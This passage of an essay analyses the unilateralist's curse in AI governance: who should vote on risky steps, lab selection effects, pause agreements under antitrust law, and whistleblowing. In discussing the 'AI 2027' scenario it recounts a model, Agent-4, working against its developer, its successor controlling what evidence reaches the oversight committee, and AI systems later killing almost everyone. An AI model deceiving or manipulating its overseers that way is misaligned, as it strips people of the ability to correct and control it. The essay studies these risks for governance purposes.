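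## Whose judgement counts as the group's

A group must know who its members are before it can vote or pool its estimates. Bostrom and colleagues write their voting rules for the actors capable of taking the step, but they leave open whether the vote should instead go to everyone competent to judge the step or everyone it would affect.

Whether a group approves a step can depend on who counts as a member. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which three actors could take a step and two of them favour it, so a vote among the three would approve it. The step would also affect millions of other people, and almost all of them think it would do harm, so a vote that included them would reject it.

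Capable actors are often easy to identify, which is one advantage of letting only them vote. Five labs, for example, would each know roughly who the other four are. Nobody has a list of everyone competent to judge a new AI model, and a vote of everyone affected by superintelligence would include more than 8 billion people.

### Why a vote of the capable is skewed

The only reason some actors cannot take a step is that they once judged it unwise and never built the means. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving these actors out of the vote skews it towards those who favour the step.

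The effect can be large. Suppose each of the five labs built the means of making the harmful release (V = −1) years ago because its estimate at the time was positive. Suppose also that half the variance in its present error carries over from that first judgement. Each lab then has a 39% chance of favouring the release, instead of 16%, and a majority vote of the five approves it 31% of the time, instead of 3%.

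Only 16% of organisations would have made the first mistake, so about 32 must have considered the question for these five to have made it. If all 32 voted, about five would favour the release on average, so it would almost never win a majority.

AI labs have gone through a selection of this kind. People who decided ten years ago that AGI was too dangerous to build are not running frontier labs today. The selection may continue inside the labs. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) mentions the departure of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon in a story about insiders who want outside restraint. When worried staff leave, the average view of those who remain becomes more optimistic, even if nobody changes their mind.

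The skew is probably smaller in AI than in the calculation, for two reasons. Most organisations have no frontier model because they lack the money and chips, so their judgement can't be inferred from their absence. And some people joined the labs because they feared AI and did not want to leave it to careless developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Such people may judge the dangers of a particular model well. But they have mostly concluded that building AI is better than staying out, so a vote among labs on whether anyone should build it would still be skewed.

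A similar selection effect applies to actors who can stop others. A state that has spent years preparing to sabotage its rivals' data centres probably considers sabotage justified more often than one that has not.

### A vote of competent judges

Giving the vote to competent judges would bring back academics, former lab staff and independent evaluators. Condorcet's theorem favours a much larger electorate only if its members are right more than half the time. A majority of 1,001 members of the public is right 90% of the time if each is right 52% of the time, but only 10% of the time if each is right 48% of the time. It is hard to know whether the public would be right more than half the time on a technical question. Experts who trained in the same field, however, may share a blind spot.

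*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority over the project. It would also let technical staff and leaders call an emergency pause. Some pauses would be mistaken because so many people could call one, but a mistaken pause does little harm if the board can lift it quickly.

Someone has to choose the experts, and a lab that chose its own board could fill it with people who share its views. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the labs, so a vote among experts may have the same selection bias as a vote among people able to act alone. Technical knowledge helps people estimate the chance of losing control of a system, but it does not settle whether the benefits justify taking that chance.

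### Governments, and actors that ignore the result

If every lab instead defers to the law of its own country, the curse applies to the governments, and the government most in favour of a step decides whether to allow it. The strength of the curse then depends on how many governments could permit the step and how well they judge it.

If governments judged twice as accurately as labs, with a typical error of 0.5 instead of 1, each would permit the harmful release 2.3% of the time. With five governments, the chance that at least one permits it would be 11%. The 2020 survey mentioned earlier found AGI projects in 37 countries. If all 37 governments could permit such a release, the risk would be 57%, about the same as with five naive labs. Far fewer countries can host a frontier training run today, but cheaper training would increase the number.

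Countries that hold an international vote may have to decide whether to include one that will not accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote too but intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. They suggest that including it may be unfair, because it would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it might also encourage countries to accept such votes.

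In the five-actor model, the chance that someone carries out a harmful project is 17% whether or not the fifth nation is excluded from the vote, provided the other four still need three votes to approve it. When the fifth nation favours the project, the project goes ahead regardless. When it opposes the project, three of the other four must approve, whether or not it has a vote.

The case for exclusion therefore depends on fairness and incentives. The other four should still listen to the fifth nation's evidence, since its estimate is as informative as anyone else's. For AI, countries could give a vote only to those that accept inspections, because a country can promise to respect the result without intending to.

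### What researchers and the public think

Surveys suggest that experts and the public would often vote differently. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the United States what effect AI would have on the country over the next 20 years. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected a positive effect, compared with only 17% of the public. But the question was about AI in general, and someone who expects AI to have a good effect may still not want anyone to build superintelligence.

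In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. On another question, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Neither slowing down nor speeding up had majority support, though the researchers may have changed their minds after three years of rapid progress.

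The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The public's answer looks much clearer than the researchers', partly because the questions were different. A researcher who wants faster progress could also want proof of safety before anyone builds superintelligence. Both surveys of the public covered only Americans, who are about 4% of the people superintelligence would affect.

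More than 133,000 people have signed a public statement from late 2025 that would give both groups a say. They demand scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in" before anyone develops superintelligence, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues discuss in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Requiring both approvals works like Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, so it protects strongly against bad projects but also blocks many good ones.

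### The committee in "AI 2027"

Writers of detailed scenarios have to decide who makes the choice at a branch point. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, has two endings that depend on a single vote. In October 2027 the leading American company, OpenBrain, suspects that its most capable model, Agent-4, is working against it. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and the government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials.

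Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and monitoring, so that work can continue at almost full speed.

In *AI 2027*'s first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and AI systems descended from it later kill almost everyone. In the second ending, two members vote differently, so the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and people keep control.

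A committee of ten should protect well against honest mistakes. If each member independently had a 16% chance of wrongly favouring a harmful step, six or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. A mistaken 6–4 vote is much more likely to come from errors or interests the members share. They have all heard the same briefing, and none of them wants to lose to China. Later in that ending, Agent-4's successor controls which evidence reaches the committee, so the members all depend on one deceptive source.

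No member represents the general public or any other country. Public pressure contributes to the vote to slow down, but in the other ending most Americans support talks with China and the President continues the race anyway. European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause, but they have no vote either.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, after the vote to slow down, the President shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and transfers most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This removes the curse among American labs because only one project is left. The committee then grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, one of them the President.

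The enlarged committee has to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. If approval requires every member's consent, enlarging the committee makes it more likely that one mistaken refusal will block a good change. The members also wonder whether the Spec should serve all humans, only Americans, or some compromise that gives each committee member's view equal weight, but they mostly avoid answering. By the end, according to the AI Futures Project's summary, the superintelligence obeys senior company and government officials, who have power over humanity's fate. The AI Futures Project does not recommend this ending as a plan, though it considers slowing down the better choice.

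The committee also has no authority over anyone else's project. In a later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. Even if the committee never made a mistake, there would be a 29% chance that at least one of two rivals, each deciding alone, would go ahead with a harmful system. In the original scenario, the main outside competitor is Chinese, and the President consults the committee and chooses to try to defeat China instead of making a deal. A small committee can remove the curse inside one project or one country, but the countries remain in a unilateralist situation.

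### Who decides in "AI 2040: Plan A"

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a deal between all the major powers, with companies in several countries advancing slowly.

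The scenario's main branch point follows the American presidential election of 2028. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, AI dominates the campaign, and in 2029 the government adopts one of five plans: a deal with China, sabotage of other projects, using America's lead for safety, an all-out race, or a complete shutdown. Ordinary voters have more influence than in "AI 2027", but only Americans can vote, and the president they choose will also decide many other things.

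China then has to agree. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, describes the remaining countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They accept the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. In effect, the plan gives the vote to the countries that can do the most with AI and compensates some of the others affected by the decision.

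Plan A relies on national regulators rather than a single global one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project explains in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could check what the others were doing. National regulation alone would recreate the curse between countries, so Plan A also relies on research transparency and on bargaining between governments.

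The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards an AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators are content with this, but American regulators want a ban. The two countries' leaders bargain, threaten and shout until both agree to ban it. More generally, countries ban a training method everywhere if a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" considers it unsafe.

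The result of such a rule depends heavily on how votes are weighted. If the United States and China each had 45% of the vote and everyone else together had 10%, any two of the three could outvote the third, so the rest of the world would matter as much as either superpower. If one superpower had 51%, it could decide alone. According to the critique, neither country would let others break a tie, and countries will hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to each other without a clearer way to settle disputes.

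One of the plan's authors replies that the team debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and considers even this loose arrangement better than the current situation. That defence is fair where the concern is honest error, because countries that can see each other's research can correct each other's estimates, but it is weaker when they have compared their evidence and still disagree.

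Another branch point comes around 2040, when people give AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Alexander writes that this should happen once "we're very certain" that the systems are fully aligned. A few dozen people could make the decision if "we" means the two governments, but if it means everyone, a large minority would probably still have doubts.

### Being right and having the right to decide

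A lab might defer to a group because the group is more likely to be correct, or because the group has a right to decide even if the lab knows more. Accuracy is a reason for the lab to consult competent people, whether or not its decision affects them. A right to decide belongs more naturally to the people who would bear the consequences, including those who know little about AI.

Accuracy is a weaker reason to follow the group's judgement when people disagree about values. Suppose everyone agrees that a project has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with a harm of C. The project is worthwhile only if C is below 19. Someone who puts C at 10 will favour it and someone who puts C at 100 will oppose it, though they agree on the facts. More evidence about the project won't resolve their disagreement, and the average of their values isn't obviously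 closer to a correct answer than either one.

A careful lab also learns less from the others' refusals. In the earlier model with signals that are 75% accurate, Lab E put the chance that the release was good at 3.6% after four refusals. If each of those labs had a 75% chance of refusing because of its values, regardless of its evidence, that chance would be 63%, and a lab that cared only about accuracy should release the model.

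A release in these circumstances would impose one lab's view of acceptable risk on everyone who rejects it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A happens. He calls this "playing Russian roulette with everyone", although he thinks every alternative is worse. Even if he is right on both points, it doesn't follow that two governments are entitled to accept the risk for the whole world. Some researchers argue that nobody should build superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent.

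Requiring every individual to consent would give each of 8 billion people a veto, which would block a joint pause as surely as it would block superintelligence. A workable system would have to rely on majorities or representatives, who may neglect people with an unusual amount at stake. For example, a patient with an incurable disease might accept a risk that most healthy people would refuse. Future generations would also live with the result, but they cannot vote.

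Voters also need information that the labs hold, and time to discuss it. Future of Being Human's *Responsible Innovation and accelerated AI development* (2025) argues that public engagement cannot work at the pace of the "AI 2027" scenario, in which capabilities jump every month and labs keep their breakthroughs secret. Governments may therefore have to slow development before the public can decide anything, including whether to speed it up again.

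If the public had a right to decide, that right would bind a lab even when the lab was confident that the public was wrong. But a right to refuse a risk is easier to defend than a right to demand one. A public vote against superintelligence would give a lab a reason to stop, while a vote in favor would still leave a lab that feared a catastrophe free not to build it.

One way to respect both grounds for deference is to divide the question. Experts would estimate the chance of catastrophe (5% in the example above), and the public would decide whether that chance was acceptable. This works best when the experts roughly agree. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 50%, the public would also have to decide which experts to believe.

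## When deferring does harm

Even a well-chosen group is sometimes wrong, and a member who defers to it will then fail to take a good step. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the world might be worse off if everyone had always followed the principle of conformity, because much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. In their 2013 working paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth orbits the sun.

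### Dissenters who were right

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that revealed how badly it was going. Most people with clearance to read the papers presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have expected to lose and kept quiet.

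Hornbein (2020) generalizes from such examples in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong. His other examples are Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Hornbein argues that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so a general rule against it would slow progress everywhere. Where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, he thinks people already understand the dangers and well-meaning lone actors matter little. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a particular action should argue about the harm that action would do.

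That last piece of advice is good, but the examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Schindler and Tubman opposed people who were not trying to serve the common good, so their opponents' disapproval was no evidence that either was mistaken. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Ellsberg, since many of those who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed. Semmelweis fits the theory better because other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but he could try handwashing in one clinic and stop if it failed. Petrov's case supports letting one person refuse an irreversible step, which is different from letting one person take it. Well-meaning people have also spread dangerous knowledge about weapons, as *The Progressive* did with the hydrogen bomb.

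Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may be more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. The historical record also can't include an action that killed everyone, since nobody would have survived to write about it, and this gap matters for AI.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public, but the public had not read the Pentagon Papers. In a note, they propose that someone in this position imagine that outsiders knew the secret and ask whether those outsiders would want it released in the real world, where few people know it. This test would probably have given Ellsberg the right answer, but someone who is too optimistic about a leak is likely to imagine a public that agrees.

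Another possible explanation is luck. A gambler who is irrationally sure of winning may still win. Luck could explain even centuries of successful defiance, because the successes may all have depended on a single bet that science would turn out well for humanity. If so, the record is weaker evidence for defiance than it appears, and people should adopt the principle of conformity now.

The last explanation leads to the opposite advice. Scholars in past centuries may have been far too deferential to authority, and the curse may have offset this by making it more likely that someone would speak up. In that case, according to Bostrom and colleagues, removing the curse while the deference remains could make things worse.

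To see how large this effect could be, suppose social pressure already makes each of the five labs hold back unless its estimate exceeds 1.13, the best threshold for a group of five. The group takes a harmful step (V = −1) 8% of the time and misses an equally good one (V = +1) 5% of the time. Each lab then learns about the curse and adds another 1.13 to its threshold, without noticing how cautious it already was. The group now takes the harmful step only 0.3% of the time but misses the good one 58% of the time. If good and harmful steps are equally common, the change helps only if a harmful step is at least seven times as bad as a missed good one.

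Before correcting for the curse, an actor should therefore ask whether other pressures on it add to the curse or offset it. Bostrom and colleagues think modern science rewards originality, so the old bias towards conformity may have largely disappeared. In an AI lab, the pressures depend on the decision. Money and competition push towards releasing a model, which adds to the curse, while an employee who wants to criticise the release faces pressure to stay silent, which offsets it.

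Several commenters on Hornbein's essay argue about whether history is a useful guide. One points out that if the inventor of the machine gun had refused, someone else would have invented it slightly later, whereas some future inventions could settle humanity's fate. Another replies that every age could have said the same. This reply is a fair warning against treating each new technology as an exception, but it applies to some steps more than others. A lab doesn't need to decide whether the present age is unique to check whether it could withdraw a particular model.

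### Institutions that catch mistakes

Armstrong doubts that society needs every actor to correct for the curse. Courts, politics, markets and universities set people against one another and get useful results from their biases. Institutions also learn from mistakes. So he would let the malaria researcher pass a doubtful molecule on, and encourage founders whom most people expect to fail.

A reliable regulator can replace much of the labs' own restraint. Suppose a regulator stops 90% of harmful releases and wrongly stops 5% of good ones. With five naive labs, the chance that a harmful release (V = −1) goes ahead falls from 58% to 6%, and the world misses 5% of good releases. Five careful labs without a regulator would do slightly worse. With both careful labs and the regulator, the chance of a harmful release would fall below 1%, but the world would miss 10% of good ones. Where the regulator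 is reliable, extra caution from the labs may not be worth the additional good releases lost.

Armstrong's examples show how institutions fail under his three conditions: rare disasters, weak regulation and new technology. When critics objected to making flu viruses more dangerous to study them, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general appeals to the value of knowledge. Those safeguards had developed around ordinary research, not accidents that could start a pandemic. When companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, governments had no effective way to control pollution, so the designers should have been much more careful. New technology raises a similar problem, because governments seldom regulate it in advance.

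Armstrong adds that large technology companies need to worry most about new products, because they can reach a huge number of people before anyone reacts. Smaller companies can worry less, since governments are more likely to succeed in regulating their products afterwards. This advice does not apply to open weights, because a small company that publishes them can also reach a huge number of people.

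Armstrong expected future AI, though not the AI of 2016, to meet all three conditions. Ten years later, AI clearly meets two of them. There is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate the risk from, and new models keep bringing abilities that regulators have not dealt with before.

Whether regulation is still weak depends on the country and the kind of release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A developer doesn't need regulators' approval before releasing a model. Regulators can demand that the developer withdraw it, but withdrawal does little once the weights are public.

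American federal policy has relied more on voluntary cooperation. According to the law firm Cravath's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), President Trump in May postponed signing an order that would have asked companies to show certain models to the government before release, because he didn't want to endanger the country's lead over China. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's view that Trump's executive order should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

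The government also intervened directly in June, when it told Anthropic to stop giving foreign governments, companies and individuals access to Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, citing national security (Cravath 2026). It reportedly acted after Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had intervened. Fable had been on general release for only a few days. The order was the sort of later stage that Armstrong has in mind, but it came after the launch and could work only because Anthropic still controlled the models. It also left one government deciding for users everywhere. President Macron of France suggested that Europeans would not buy American models if they feared that Washington might "flip the switch".

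Regulation has therefore improved most for models that companies run on their own servers. It is still weak for open-weight models and for training runs inside a company, which can be dangerous before there is any product to withdraw. In either case, a lab can't assume that someone else will catch its mistake.

### Thinking alone and acting together

A group is more accurate than its members only if they make different mistakes. If people defer too early, the group loses the independent judgements that made it worth following. A commenter on Hornbein's essay describes a country where 90% of people take their opinion on some question from the same guru. The other 10% follow many different teachers, but all think the guru is wrong. Someone who simply counted opinions would label the minority as lone actors, although their agreement is much better evidence than the majority's.

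The commenter cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that when forecasters who usually think differently reach the same conclusion, people should be even more confident in it. Suppose a lab has two safety reviews that are each right 75% of the time, and that before the reviews a release is equally likely to be good or bad. If the reviews are independent and both favour the release, it has a 90% chance of being good. If the second review merely copied the first, the chance is still 75%.

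The commenter's remedy is "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." By this they mean that everyone should form their own view of the world, but important actions should depend on many views combined. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that people comply in action while continuing to disagree in thought. The commenter adds a reason to keep disagreeing, which is that the group needs the disagreement.

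The advice works only if people state their views before hearing everyone else's. Suppose 15 labs, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time, announce in turn whether they favour a release, and each gives an earlier lab's signal the same weight as its own. If the first two labs are in favour, the third should agree even if its own signal is bad, because it has two good signals against one. The fourth learns nothing from the third's announcement, so it should agree too, as should every later lab. The group ends up wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 2% if all 15 voted by their own signals. Each lab acts sensibly, but most of their evidence goes unused. The labs could avoid this by writing down their estimates and revealing them together.

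AI lab employees came fairly close to following the advice to think independently but act together when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. The Decoder notes that the signatories' published comments reveal disagreements among them. They could still support the same request to the government without pretending to share the same reasons. But a request is easy to agree on, and the advice would be harder to follow if a lab had to forgo a release that it still believed was good.

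Deferring also gives people less reason to think carefully. A lab that decides alone gets the full benefit of a better safety test, but a lab with one vote in five may skip the test to save money because it expects the others to outvote it. Some knowledge also comes only from acting. Semmelweis could not have shown that handwashing worked if he had needed a majority of doctors to agree before he tried it. A group that wants good judgement from its members should therefore leave them free to run small, reversible experiments, and require agreement only for steps that could do widespread or lasting harm.

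Sometimes stating an opinion is itself dangerous, as it would have been for Rotblat in 1939. People can safely voice most arguments about whether to build or release AI without acting on them, but this doesn't extend to the details of a new weapon or a method of attack. People who know such details can still compare views in a small group.

### When deference helps the powerful

Deference makes it easier for a group to act together, even if everyone else would be better off with the group divided. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine mafia bosses who have formed a cartel. Any of them could destroy it by leaving, and society is safer if each leaves as soon as it suits him. But the bosses might even believe that they serve the common good, and then they could sincerely follow the principle of conformity and preserve the cartel. The 2016 version no longer treats this as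 a separate objection, drops the mafia example, and moves Ellsberg to the discussion of history.

The omission matters for AI because a pact among labs to slow down resembles a cartel. In both, a few powerful companies restrain themselves, and any of them can break the agreement. That instability is good for customers when the agreement is a cartel, but may be bad for everyone when it is a pause. Outsiders have to work out which kind of agreement they are looking at, and the labs have reasons to call either one a safety measure.

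*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering its purpose, and a joint pause could count as one. A unilateral pause raises little concern under competition law because it involves no agreement.

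Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The lab notifies the others, and they pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the labs formally bind one another. The commitments, inspections and penalties that make the pause hold would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

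Safety may not be an adequate defence under competition law. An American association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued before the Supreme Court that competition on price would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American competition law. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders, but a company's lawyers might not want to spend years in court testing that.

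Within a week of Amodei's September call for a slowdown, four subscribers filed a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and they believe that companies are kept accountable by the same independence that produces the curse.

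Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who heads one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said he personally thought that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking protection from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October the companies were seeking a broad one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

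Legal experts are less hostile to cooperation than this suggests. Most respondents to a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted the agencies to explain what labs may do. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

The labs can gain a lot from cooperation that restricts very little, such as sharing their estimates of the harm. They don't have to promise anything, because a lab that wants the best for the world has its own reason to hold back once it has seen the evidence. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they may have kept to models already on the market for fear of attracting regulators' attention. A 2015 law already lets competitors share information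 about cyber threats, and Congress could extend it to dangers from AI models. The extension should cover evidence of danger but not prices or launch dates.

Shared evidence would not stop a race between labs that all know the danger and continue anyway. Felstead's cleanest solution to such a race is a law that requires every frontier developer to stop at a defined level of capability. Companies that obey a legal order are not conspiring, and a legislature rather than the companies would choose the level. The law would address the objection about powerful groups better than an exemption would, but it wouldn't fully address Ferguson's concern, because large companies may lobby for rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

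If Congress prefers an exemption, Felstead would limit it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. A cartel would find those terms hard to accept, since it profits from a lasting restriction that nobody examines.

### Employees who disclose risks

People inside a lab can also act alone. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Other employees may go further and disclose a danger that their colleagues want to keep private. Anyone who does this resembles Ellsberg and seems to go against the principle of conformity.

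The curse is a problem for leaks because so many people can make them. Suppose 5,000 employees at a lab have access to something that would do harm if leaked. If each independently has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly thinking a leak would help, there is a 99% chance that at least one does. Confidentiality agreements and the fear of dismissal prevent many harmful leaks, but they also discourage useful warnings.

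Those pressures change what an employee can learn from colleagues' silence. Suppose an employee has evidence, right 75% of the time, that disclosing a risk would do good. If four colleagues with equally reliable evidence felt free to speak and all stayed silent, the chance that disclosure was good would be only 3.6%, as it was for Lab E. But if each colleague would speak up only one time in ten when their evidence favoured disclosure, the chance would be 71%. With twenty such colleagues, it would still be 51%. An employee should take open disagreement from informed colleagues much more seriously than silence, but allow for the possibility that some of them have a financial interest in the company.

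The content of an employee's disclosure matters more than the number of colleagues who object. Evidence that a model has deceived its developers lets other people judge the danger, while instructions for a cyberattack or a pathogen can do harm as soon as they are public. If a warning depends on dangerous details, the employee can take it to a regulator or an outside evaluator, who can check the details without spreading them.

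The whistleblower in "AI 2027" left the decision about Agent-4 to others. An employee who steals a model's weights and publishes them might appeal to the public interest, as Ellsberg did, but would give the public no say in whether to release them.
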